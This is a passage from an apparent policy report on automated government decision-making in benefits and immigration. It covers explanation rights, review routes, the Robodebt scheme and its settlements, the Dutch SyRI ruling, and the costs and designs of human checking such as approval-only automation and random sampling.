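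The GDPR right is strongest where a decision is fully automated or where somebody relies heavily on a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on output from many high-risk AI systems, including those used for public benefits. Anyone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 doesn't help people refused by software that isn't AI. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, on which Article 86 relies, by up to 16 months, so people might not be able to use it until December 2027.

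According to Information and Privacy Commission NSW, French law requires a public authority to state explicitly when it bases an individual decision on an algorithm, even if nobody asks. On request, the authority must also provide the rules and main features of the processing, and it must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm handled that person's case.

The UK has concentrated on a register. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish a short description of each tool, followed by technical details. In 2024 the government made the standard mandatory for central departments' tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Progress was slow at first, and in March 2025 a parliamentary committee complained that only 33 records had been public that January. A year earlier, the NSW Ombudsman had found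 275 systems in that Australian state alone. The two lists use different criteria, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many British tools were missing from the register.

A tenant still could not learn from a full register whether a listed tool had assessed her application. The register would be more useful to journalists, researchers and advocates, who could compare systems and ask about them before anyone complained.

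### Two letters about the same refusal

Suppose the tenant normally earns $910 a week, and the income limit for the subsidy is $950. She worked extra shifts in one week of August and received $320 in overtime. Under the subsidy rules one-off payments don't count, but the program included this one. The department could send her this letter:

> We have assessed your application for a rent subsidy. You do not qualify because your income is above the limit. We use automated tools to help us make fair and consistent decisions. You can ask for a review within 28 days.

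Or it could send this one:

> We have refused your application for a rent subsidy because we calculated your income as $990 a week, which is above the limit of $950. A computer program (version 4.1) averaged the four payslips you sent us, which showed $910 for each of the weeks ending 7, 14 and 28 August and $1,230 for the week ending 21 August. It treated all of this as regular pay. One-off payments do not count. No official has checked the result. If a figure is wrong, or a payment was a one-off, you have 28 days to tell us. An official will then look at your payslips and can change the decision.

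Both letters disclose the automation and offer a review, so both would satisfy a rule that only required notice. But the tenant could not find the mistake by reading the first letter. In the second, she can see the $1,230 and remember the extra shifts. Without the overtime, her average is $910, which is $40 under the limit.

The second letter roughly follows the advice of the NSW Ombudsman, which says an agency's reasons should include whether and how much it used automation, what information the system processed, the date and version of the technology, and how it works in lay terms. The version number won't mean anything to the tenant at first, but if the department later discovers that version 4.1 mishandled overtime, it can find everyone affected, and she can check her letter. The Ombudsman now accepts that a prominent web page may sometimes be enough, but not always where a decision has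 serious effects. A web page would probably be enough for a small toll refund, but a person refused a rent subsidy should get a letter.

The program already has the figures for the second letter, so writing it should take little work. A model that estimates hardship from dozens of facts is harder to explain. The Court of Justice's suggestion helps but isn't enough by itself. "You would have qualified if your income had been $40 a week lower" is true in this case, but the tenant would conclude only that she earns too much. She also needs to see what data the system used.

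The same applies when an official relies on an AI summary of her file. If the department sent it to her with its decision, she could notice that the summary had left out her letter about overtime.

### Gaming, trade secrets and unreadable detail

Explaining eligibility rules can make applications more accurate. If the tenant learns that one-off payments don't count, she can label hers correctly. Some officials worry that people will game a system once they know how it works, but this is a weak argument for hiding the rules, because forging a payslip is fraud whether or not she knows them.

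The worry about people gaming a system is more serious when the system chooses whom to investigate. If an agency revealed that its fraud model ignores claims under $500, some people would claim $490. The agency could keep that threshold secret and still disclose that it uses a model, what kinds of data the model uses and how often it flags innocent people. Staff can also game a system. An aged care assessor, for example, might change an answer to raise somebody's funding. That risk is a reason to check a sample of assessments, but it hardly justifies keeping the rules from the people they affect.

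Some New South Wales officials also told the Ombudsman's office that publishing even the name of a system could create a cyber security risk. This may be true of a few systems, but the published list was still long after the Ombudsman invited departments to identify information that should be left out for security or confidentiality reasons.

The best time to deal with trade secrets is before an agency signs a contract, because it is harder afterwards, as O'Brien found. The Information and Privacy Commission NSW urges agencies to ask who will hold the information, in what form, and how people will get access to it, and it publishes a contract clause they can use. Holding Redlich notes that the ruling in the case doesn't prevent agencies from negotiating access. A supplier might charge more for this or refuse, but without a worked calculation, an agency can't properly check its own decisions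 either.

Most people can't read code, and a long technical notice may be worse than a short one, as critics say, so different readers need different things. The tenant needs a letter with her figures in it, while a tenants' group with a lawyer and a programmer needs the complete rules. A good test of the rules is whether an outsider could apply them to somebody's answers and reach the same result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not yet tell whether the aged care department's October 2026 release passed that test. Outsiders who can recalculate results may find a mistake that also affects people who never questioned their letters.

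## How people challenge automated decisions

A tenant who finds the mistake in her refusal letter has four main ways to challenge the decision: ask the housing department to look again, apply to a tribunal, go to court, or complain to an ombudsman. She usually does this after the decision has taken effect. Robodebt, the federal scheme that unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from welfare recipients, shows how badly these routes can work when a system makes the same mistake with everybody.

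### Four routes

| Route | Who decides | What they can do | Time and cost | Effect on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Another official in the agency | Usually replace the decision | Weeks or months; usually free | None |
| Merits review | A tribunal | Usually replace the decision | Often months; free or a modest fee | None directly |
| Judicial review | A court | Set aside an unlawful decision | Months or years; expensive | The ruling on the law applies to similar cases |
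| Complaint | An ombudsman | Recommend a remedy | Varies widely; free | Can cover the whole system, but only as advice |

The tenant's obvious first step is internal review, because another official can correct the overtime mistake and grant the subsidy. In New South Wales, the agency normally has 21 days to complete the review if the state's tribunal could later hear the case. But the official's job is to decide her application, and they may never check whether the program has miscounted other tenants' overtime.

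Chaney (2026), an independent member of the federal parliament, writes in the policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that federal aged care reviews may take up to 90 days and that the reviewer can't replace the tool's result.

One advantage of merits review is that the tribunal is independent of the agency. Many people manage without a lawyer, and the first tribunal review of a federal social security decision is free. But a tribunal can hear only the cases, and use only the powers, that a statute gives it. According to Chaney, under the tool planned for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, even the tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess the person and run the tool again.

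Judicial review is the hardest route to use but can have the widest effect. *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism* (Jobberns and Guihot, 2024) describes two of the grounds in the federal Act of 1977: the law didn't authorise the decision, or the decision-maker used the power improperly. A person normally has 28 days to apply, and may have to pay the government's legal costs if they lose. Few tenants would take that risk over a rent subsidy, but if one did and won, the court's ruling on what counts as income would apply to every tenant.

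Jobberns and Guihot also found 35 federal Acts that let computers make decisions. Parliament passed most of them with little or no debate about the risks, so later review of the decisions matters more.

Of the four, only an ombudsman can set out to investigate a whole system, as ombudsmen did with Revenue NSW's garnishee orders and the aged care tool. The tenant pays nothing to complain and doesn't need a legal argument. But the ombudsman may decline her complaint, and the agency can reject any recommendations.

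The New South Wales promise of "a quick and efficient review" probably refers to internal review, since the other three are seldom quick. The government didn't set a deadline or say whether the reviewer must be able to replace the decision, or whether the agency must wait for the outcome before taking someone's money. The Australian Council of Social Service was more specific, telling a Senate inquiry into AI that people should receive reasons, a fair chance to challenge the decision, and information about where to get help. Providing that information costs little and would help people who have never appealed a decision.

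### How Robodebt created debts

Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was meant to find people who had been overpaid social security because they had under-reported their earnings. Centrelink, the federal social security service, compared the earnings people had reported with income records from the tax office.

The comparison was flawed because social security payments depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The system divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

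Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $13,000 in total. She then loses her job, earns nothing in the second half, and claims unemployment payments only for those 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,000 each | Nothing |
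| Did she claim a payment? | No | Yes |
| What the system assumed she earned | $500 each | $500 each |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $200 each |

She correctly reported no income while she was out of work, and her employer correctly reported $13,000 to the tax office. The system spread the $13,000 over 26 fortnights, counted $500 as unreported income in each of the 13 when she claimed, and calculated a debt of $2,600. Averaging is accurate for somebody with the same wage all year, but people who claim unemployment payments have often just lost a job or do casual work, so the method was least reliable for the people Centrelink used it on.

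*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment that approved the first settlement, describes how Centrelink then automatically sent a letter pointing out the difference and asking the person to confirm or update their income by a certain date. If the person did not send enough to explain the difference, the system assumed that they had earned the money in equal amounts and had reported their income wrongly. It then sent a second letter demanding repayment. The government could take unpaid debts from tax refunds or bank accounts, add a penalty, and use private debt collectors.

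This effectively reversed the burden of proof. The government should have had evidence of a debt before demanding money, but people had to prove that they didn't owe it. Some needed payslips or bank statements from years earlier, and many struggled to get them. The woman in the example would have to show that she had no earnings in certain fortnights, and she might need help from an employer that had since closed.

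Robodebt's second letter told people that they could ask for a review, so the scheme already had, formally, the right of appeal that many AI principles call for.

### Tribunal rulings that changed nothing

Some people used that right and won. By 30 May 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, then the federal merits review body, had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government kept using averaging for another two and a half years. Justice Murphy wrote that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following these rulings, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question.

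A tribunal's decision in one case doesn't bind an agency in the next, so a department that honestly thinks a ruling is wrong may continue to apply its own view. But the department didn't appeal against these rulings. The first level of the tribunal normally didn't publish social security decisions, whereas an appeal to the second level would have made them public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later royal commission's finding that this lack of publication "shielded" the department from adverse publicity.

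The rulings didn't necessarily reach the officials who needed them either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant 2017 decision that robodebts were legally unenforceable, even though her staff were reviewing such debts.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation could have exposed the problem. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that a senior official in the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving out that advice and making misleading statements about it. The commission called this serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence to refer the official for prosecution.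 An ombudsman can examine a whole system, but usually has to rely on the agency for the documents.

### How the courts ended the scheme

The government could also avoid a court ruling by dropping an individual debt. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, challenged a debt of about $4,000 in the Federal Court. The government reduced the debt to zero before the court ruled on averaging, which left little for a judge to decide, and the scheme continued.

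Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato. On 27 November 2019 the government agreed to court declarations that her debt was invalid, because the information it had could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed the money. The defect resembled the one at Revenue NSW, where the law also required a decision-maker to be satisfied of certain matters before acting. From July 2020 the government refunded what it had collected on averaged debts and cancelled the unpaid balances.

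The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, eight days before the Amato declarations. The parties settled in November 2020, on the first day of the trial, and Justice Murphy approved the $112 million settlement in June 2021. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

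A royal commission that began in August 2022 published thousands of documents, many of which the lawyers had not seen when they settled. Two class members used them to try to reopen the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to know, or be reckless about, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, without admitting liability.

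Beach (2026) approved the new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* on 23 June 2026. The judge thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, when the problems had become apparent. No court had to decide whether any official had committed misfeasance.

### How many people and how much money

Published counts of the people affected differ by more than 200,000, and Justice Murphy's figures explain most of the difference. Two of the numbers below come from subtracting one of his totals from another.

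| Group | People, approximately | First settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged debt, nothing collected | 52,000 | Debt cancelled, no payment |
| Averaged debt, some or all collected | 381,000 | Payment on top of the refund |
| Debt first averaged, then recalculated; eligible for payment | 13,000 | Payment |
| Debt based on the person's own records, or recalculated and not eligible | 202,000 | No payment |
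| **Whole class** | **648,000** | |

The first two groups are the 433,000 people against whom the government unlawfully asserted debts. Adding the third gives 446,000, which is probably the basis for the figure of about 450,000 in Garbutt-Young's AAP news report, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The 202,000 had received a Robodebt letter, but their final debts were based on payslips or similar evidence and may well have been correct. The Australian Prime Minister's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives "more than 500,000 victims", which is too many for the first three groups and too few for the whole class. That figure may include some of the people whose debts Centrelink recalculated.

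Garbutt-Young puts the cost at more than $2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the two settlements and the $1.763 billion in withdrawn debts. But the government had collected only about $751 million of those debts, so its refunds and settlements come to at most $1.41 billion, not counting its own legal and administrative costs.

The first settlement paid about 394,000 people an average of roughly $260 each after legal costs. The second provides $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving a loss. Others can get $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them, and people with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Bereaved relatives can claim if the debt contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

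Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are due to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026. Some people who received an unlawful demand in 2016 will have waited 12 years for full compensation.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later applied the two specifically about automated decision-making to the aged care tool. In recommendation 17.1, the commission asked for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and rules that independent experts can examine. It also asked the government to consider legislation to set consistent rules for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department repeated this recommendation in *Use of automated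 decision-making by government*, a paper for a public consultation that ended in January 2025.

Under recommendation 17.2, the government would consider having a new or existing body audit the technology and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

A clear path to review would probably not have stopped Robodebt, because people could already ask for a review. Publishing the rules might have stopped it, because a welfare lawyer who read that the system divided annual income by 26 could have seen the problem without waiting for a client. A monitoring body could also have compared the 29 tribunal rulings and noticed that they all concerned the same method.

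But Recommendation 17.2 doesn't mention lawfulness, and Robodebt's central defect was legal. A program can divide annual income by 26 correctly and treat everyone alike, yet produce results with no basis in law. A monitoring body should therefore also be able to check legal authority and get the agency's legal advice directly, instead of relying on officials to hand it over. The commission recommended giving the Ombudsman another power to obtain information and legally requiring departments to assist investigations.

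### Why individual appeals miss systematic errors

Suppose a program decides 200,000 applications and wrongly refuses 10,000 people for the same reason. If 3% of them ask for a review and all succeed, the agency corrects 300 decisions, and the other 9,700 people still have the wrong result. The agency could report that it changed only 0.15% of its decisions, which would make the system sound very accurate.

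The Robodebt figures are consistent with this. The tribunal had rejected averaging about 29 times by May 2017, while the government had asserted averaged debts against 433,000 people by the time the scheme ended. The tribunal count leaves out internal reviews, unsuccessful appeals and everything after May 2017, so these figures don't give an appeal rate. But they show that a very large error can appear only rarely in a tribunal's records.

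The two settlements offer better evidence about who takes up a remedy. In the first, people didn't have to apply. The government sorted them into groups from its own records, calculated each payment with a simple interest formula, and paid those whose bank details it had. The accounting firm KPMG checked the results. This method covered about 394,000 people. For the second settlement, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) required people to register by 6 March 2026. Justice Beach said about 116,000 did, and Garbutt-Young's figure of 125,000 probably includes late registrations. At least 446,000 people could have claimed, so roughly a quarter registered.

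Registering for compensation is easier than appealing in that nobody has to argue that the government was wrong. But people had already received refunds, and the notice told them only that the fixed payment would be between $350 and $1,750. Some may not have thought it worth reliving the experience. Most eligible people did not register, despite a simple form, national publicity and the offer of money. A larger share is unlikely to have appealed against a confusing debt letter in 2016.

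The people who most need a review may be the least able to ask for one. Justice Murphy described many of the people affected as marginalised or vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge the debts. Somebody with a serious mental illness, no fixed address or little English is more likely to miss a deadline and to rely on the payment. One person who objected to the 2026 settlement argued that vulnerable people who had been paid automatically the first time would not realise they now had to register.

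### Remedies that reach people who don't appeal

When the agency finds an error that affects many cases, the most direct solution is to decide all of those cases again. Once the housing department knew which version of its program had miscounted overtime, it could recalculate the income of everyone refused under that version and pay those who qualified. The 2020 refunds show that the government could do this for hundreds of thousands of people once it accepted that it was wrong.

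This works best when the agency already holds the information it needs. In the subsidy program, officials can't always tell overtime from regular pay on a payslip, so they would have to contact some tenants. A formula also can't measure the distress that a false debt caused, so the second Robodebt settlement offers individual assessments. An agency can still return the money first and ask for evidence of further harm later.

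A second remedy is to stop collecting a debt while somebody disputes it. The Royal Commission recommended this for Services Australia, except where the law expressly allows collection to continue. On the $2,600 debt in the example, a 90-day pause would cost the government about $32 in interest at 5% a year. Without the pause, the woman might lose a tax refund she needed for rent. Some people would dispute correct debts just to gain time, and a few would become harder to collect from, but a deadline for the agency's review would limit both problems. A pause doesn't help the tenant, because her case involves no debt. She would need provisional payments, which the department might not get back if the refusal was correct.

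Class actions let people share the cost of a court case, and in Australia they generally include everyone affected who doesn't opt out. Gordon Legal ran the Robodebt case for no fee unless it won, and agreed to cover the applicants' costs if they lost. Justice Murphy thought nobody could have brought the case otherwise. The firm's reasonable costs were $8.4 million. For the later appeal, a litigation funder also contributed and planned to ask for $71.25 million of the compensation, but Justice Beach allowed $35 million. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the funder had gone to an appeals court by August 2026.

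A class action is a realistic remedy only when the total loss is big enough to interest a law firm. A program that wrongly charges 5,000 people a $20 late fee has taken $100,000, much less than a large case costs. Class actions are also slow, and people may settle before they know what the government knew, as happened in the first Robodebt settlement.

Successful reviews could also trigger an audit. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia and the Department of Social Services identify important tribunal decisions and alert senior officers to them. A firmer rule would require an outside auditor to investigate if, for example, reviewers or the tribunal changed five decisions for the same reason within three months. Under such a rule, the 29 rulings would probably have triggered an audit of Robodebt in its second year.

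The trigger should count cases the agency concedes as well as those it loses. Suppose 50 people appeal, and the agency concedes the 40 strongest cases and wins eight of the other ten. The tribunal has overturned only 20% of the decisions it heard, but 84% of the people who appealed got a different result. As with the aged care reviews, even a properly counted rate doesn't measure how many other people the error affects. To find out, the auditor would have to check decisions about a random sample of people who never complained. The Law Council of Australia proposed random human audits to the Senate inquiry for much the same reason, and was particularly concerned about people who can't easily get legal help.

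### Challenging the system itself

A court can rule on an automated system without deciding whether it was wrong about any particular person, as a Dutch case showed in 2020. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the Dutch state over the law that authorised System Risk Indication (SyRI), a system that combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud.

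On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the Dutch law authorizing SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and didn't rule out using technology for it. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators it used, so the court could not check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. The government also didn't automatically tell people when SyRI flagged them. The court found that the law didn't fairly balance fraud prevention against privacy and declared that it had no binding effect. The government didn't appeal.

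The campaigners didn't need to find someone with a wrong score, which would have been almost impossible because people weren't told their scores. The government's secrecy also weakened its own case, whereas in an individual appeal secrecy usually makes the applicant's case harder. The government could not end the case by correcting one person's record, as happened with Masterton's debt.

The same approach would be harder in New South Wales, which has no human rights act like those in Victoria and Queensland. A group would probably have to persuade the court that it had enough of an interest to sue, then argue that the system exceeded the agency's legal powers. Such a case might still have worked against Robodebt, because the main argument was about income averaging and didn't depend on any one person's payslips. Parliament could make these cases easier by letting recognised welfare or disability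 groups ask a court to rule on whether a system is lawful.

### Whether more reviews would swamp the tribunals

The strongest practical objection to wider review rights is that tribunals can't handle the number of cases. Chaney, who wants both internal and external review for high-risk automated decisions, concedes that a large number of reviews could burden the government. One of Chaney's constituents suggested a way to "qualify" appeals so that they don't overwhelm the system.

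The objection is right if reviews happen one at a time. If one in ten of the 433,000 people with averaged debts had gone to a tribunal, and each case had taken a member half a day, the hearings would have occupied about 98 members for a year. People with unrelated cases, such as a refused disability pension, would also have waited longer.

But nearly all of those 43,300 people would have been asking the same question. The tribunal or a court could choose a few representative cases, put the others on hold, and have the agency apply the answer to everybody, including people who never appealed. This would work only if the agency couldn't end a test case by paying the person who brought it, and if it had to publish the ruling and either follow it or appeal promptly. An early ruling against averaging would have stopped the government from creating the debts and saved it most of the later refunds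 and settlements.

Chaney suggests that some low-risk uses might not need review rights. That would save time on small matters such as toll refunds, but a small error can affect many people, and without reviews the agency may never learn of it. A better compromise is to let people report mistakes through a short form, have an official check a sample of the reports, and reserve the tribunal for larger losses. Someone owed $20 wouldn't get a hearing, but if the program had underpaid thousands of drivers, the agency could find the error and pay them all.

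## What human checking costs and what automation saves

Having an official check every decision before it takes effect might prevent expensive mass appeals, but the checks also cost money, and a tenant has to wait for her subsidy while her file sits in the official's queue. An agency with a fixed budget has to decide which mistakes are worth the delay and expense of looking for them.

### The case for automating

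A delayed decision can harm people as much as a wrong one. The UK's Access to Work program pays for support that disabled people need in their jobs. According to VODG's *National Audit Office Report on Access to Work* (2026), auditors concluded that the program's backlogs had made people's jobs less secure and put pressure on employers' cash flow, particularly in small businesses.

In Canada, refugees' applications for permanent residence sat untouched for an average of 15 to 20 months before staff prepared them for a first assessment, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023). Delay also created more work, because the applicant's medical exam had expired in over a third of the backlogged applications that the auditors examined across several programs.

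Automation can't clear every queue, though. Canada limits how many refugees it admits each year, and at the start of 2022 one program had three times as many people waiting as it could admit that year. Even if software had assessed them all in seconds, most would still have had to wait for a place.

Officials also treat similar people differently. The Canadian auditors found that waits depended partly on which office received the application. The office in Dar es Salaam had about as many staff as the one in Rome but five times the assigned workload. Results can vary too. In Australian aged care, top-level packages were far more common in some regions than others.

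New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes a 2022 parliamentary committee inquiry into study permits, held after approval rates for French-speaking African applicants fell as low as 27%. The committee concluded that racial bias was a factor. Officers were already using software that summarised applications, so the bias may not have been purely human. But a fixed rule would at least apply the same test to the same recorded facts, and anyone who could read the rule could check whether it was fair.

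UK departments must find savings of at least 5%, or nearly £14 billion, by 2028–29, according to Global Government Forum's *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams*. If an agency can't hire more staff, the time they spend confirming simple income calculations leaves less for reading letters about hardship. The NSW Government made this argument in the same part of its strategy as the promise on unilateral decisions, where it hoped automation would free up time for "more critical or frontline work".

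### Forecast savings and reported savings

The UK government expects digital technology and AI to save £45 billion a year (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’*). Reported savings are much smaller so far. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) puts the year's efficiencies at about £9.2 billion, of which departments attributed £366 million, or 4%, to technology and digital transformation.

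That is less than 1% of the forecast, but the comparison is a little unfair because it covers a single year and some savings from digital services fall into other categories, such as service redesign. But departments supplied the figures themselves, and the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the UK government's spending, has not checked them.

Some of the savings had little to do with decisions about individuals, and a government could make them without letting a computer refuse anyone a benefit. HMRC, the tax authority, saved about £26 million by retiring old systems and cutting software licences. DWP, the department that pays benefits and pensions, saved £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people needed to call. Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* reports that AI tools for removing sensitive details from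 police recordings could save over 11,000 days of work a month if every force used them.

There is little evidence yet of larger gains. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) found "indications of positive impact" on service and productivity from the department's experiments, which included AI. DWP forecasts that one large program that uses automation will save £2.38 for every £1 spent, but it expects no net return until 2027–28, later than it previously reported.

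Human checking can also save money. By March 2025 DWP had about 6,000 people reviewing existing Universal Credit claims, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. They had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, about £505 per claim before the cost of the reviewers. Such reviews can pay for themselves because they find overpayments. Checking refusals usually increases spending, because each wrongful refusal an official corrects adds a person to pay, so a finance department has less reason to fund those checks.

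### Checking 1.6 million decisions

An agency that makes 1.6 million decisions a year, roughly the number of garnishee orders that Revenue NSW issued in 2018–19, would make 6,400 each working day, assuming 250 working days a year. If each decision took five minutes to check, the checking would take about 533 hours a day. The agency would need about 71 reviewers, each working 7.5 hours a day. If each check took ten seconds, it would need between two and three reviewers.

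The table assumes that a reviewer costs $120,000 a year, including overheads.

| Time per decision | Full-time reviewers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.4 | $0.3 million |
| 2 minutes | 28 | $3.4 million |
| 5 minutes | 71 | $8.5 million |
| 20 minutes | 284 | $34.1 million |

These numbers are slightly too low because they leave out holidays, training and sick leave. If each reviewer worked 220 days a year, the five-minute check would need 81 people.

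A five-minute check would cost about $5.30 per decision, while Revenue NSW recovered only about $11 per garnishee order. If a manager could afford three reviewers, each order would get less than 13 seconds. That is barely enough time to open a file, so the reviewers would have to work from a summary screen. If the summaries nearly always looked fine, the next step would be to approve a whole list of them at once. An agency can therefore end up with batch approval without anyone deciding that human judgement doesn't matter.

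Officials who formally decide each case may still have very little time for it. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal government figures suggest Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application.

But the number of reviewers needed depends on whether the agency counts orders or people. The 1.6 million orders concerned only about 237,500 people, because Revenue NSW often tried several banks for the same person. If officials had reviewed each person once, before the first order, they would have had 950 people to review a day. That would take about 11 reviewers at five minutes per person, or 63 at half an hour. Some people's circumstances would have changed during the year and needed another look, but a proper check would still have cost much less than reviewing every order.

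### Automating approvals but not refusals

Several designs try to keep most of automation's speed while using officials where they matter most. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, lets software approve applications in whole or in part, but not refuse them or recommend refusal. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, states that trained officers make all refusals.

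For visitor visas, a tool identifies routine applications, including some from people Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, and approves their eligibility. An officer then checks for security or criminal problems and makes the final decision. The officer can also overturn the tool's approval, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. In a few programs, software can make the whole approval decision. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorisation, which many visitors need before flying to Canada, as one of these.

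The advantage is that a faulty tool can't refuse anyone by itself. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) also claims that eligibility assessments for simple files are "87% faster", meaning they take 87% less time. This figure covers only one stage of the process, so applicants didn't necessarily get their visas that much sooner.

Automation's savings are limited mainly because officers still have to handle every refusal. The refusal rate for visitor visas was 51% in the first nine months of 2025, up from 39% in 2023, according to IRCC's *Management of Expired and Cancelled Visas* (2025). Since Canada approved 981,000 visitor visas in that period, it must have refused about a million. If a department saves time on approvals but doesn't give that time to the officers who consider refusals, applicants still get a hurried decision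 from a person.

An officer might also assume that something is wrong with an application because the tool didn't approve it. IRCC trains officers not to make this assumption. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (*Is This Not Enough?*, 2026) explain that officers don't see the visa tool's rules or its analysis of a file. That should reduce the tool's influence, but an officer asked to assess eligibility can presumably work out that the tool didn't approve the application.

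### Sending unclear cases to people

In April 2021 IRCC introduced a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner was sponsoring them for permanent residence. The tool approved the eligibility of straightforward applications and sent the rest to officers. The department planned to use some of the saved time for the harder cases, so that everyone would wait less.

The Auditor General of Canada found that applications with automatic approval took 7.7 months on average, compared with 9.5 months for those that officers assessed manually. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to officers, and these applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. The department had not monitored whether the tool reduced waiting times overall.

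In its reply, *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023), IRCC argued that equal waits were "not expected or possible", because harder cases often need more documents or checks. That is reasonable, and the figures don't show that Haitian applicants waited longer than they would have without the tool. But the tool made it easy to meet a target by finishing the simple cases first. The auditors found that officials knew they were leaving manual cases behind to meet higher admission targets, and had no plan to reduce the difference in waits.

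Yameena Ansari, another lawyer whom New Canadian Media interviewed, said applicants have no formal way to challenge how the department sorts their files. An appeal doesn't help someone who is still waiting for a decision.

IRCC's impact assessment for the visitor visa tool rated the tool's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Das and colleagues compared this assessment with Reddit posts in which applicants described how waiting and refusals affected jobs, weddings and family visits. One pregnant woman was trying to get her parents to Canada before her baby was due. The posts aren't a representative sample, and only about 5% of the roughly 3,200 posts belonged to groups specifically about visitor visas. But they show why an agency should count waiting as an effect of its system.

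An agency that uses this design should report waiting times separately for automatic and manual cases, and move staff to manual cases if the gap grows. Otherwise, the people who most need human judgement may wait longest for it.

### Checking a random sample

An agency can check a random sample of decisions instead of every one, and investigate any errors it finds. IRCC has officers fully review a percentage of the visitor visa applications that its tool would approve. IRCC's (2023) impact assessment for another set of tools also describes ongoing checks on whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as the tools.

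If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, each randomly chosen decision has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right. The probability that all *n* decisions in a sample are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Reviewing those 300 files carefully, at half an hour each, would take one person 20 working days. The agency could do this every month with roughly one full-time reviewer, but would need 71 to check all 1.6 million decisions for five minutes each.

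Finding no errors in 300 files doesn't mean there are none. If 1% of 1.6 million decisions are wrong, that is 16,000 mistakes, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in 20. If the error rate is 0.1%, the sample has only a 26% chance of including an error, and the agency would need to check about 3,000 files to raise that chance to 95%.

The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only half, the chance of finding at least one at a 1% error rate falls from 95% to 78%. Experienced staff with full access to the files should therefore do these reviews, preferably without knowing what the system decided.

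Errors that affect a small group are easy to miss. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 10% of applicants from one country, who make up 2% of all applicants, and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.2%, so a general sample of 300 files has a 45% chance of including at least one of these refusals. If the agency takes 30 files from that group alone, the chance is 96%. The agency should therefore take separate samples from groups that the program might treat differently, as well as a general one.

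Canada's sample of automatic approvals also misses people who wrongly had to wait for an officer or whom an officer wrongly refused. It can find only people whom the tool should not have approved, so an agency needs to sample the other cases too. Sampling helps people outside the sample only if the agency, after finding an error, looks for everyone else with the same problem.

### Giving people time to object

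A fourth approach is to tell people what the agency intends to do and wait before doing it. HMRC adopted this after a mistake with Child Benefit payments. In August 2025 it began comparing benefit records with travel data from the Home Office, which controls the UK's borders, to find parents who had moved abroad.

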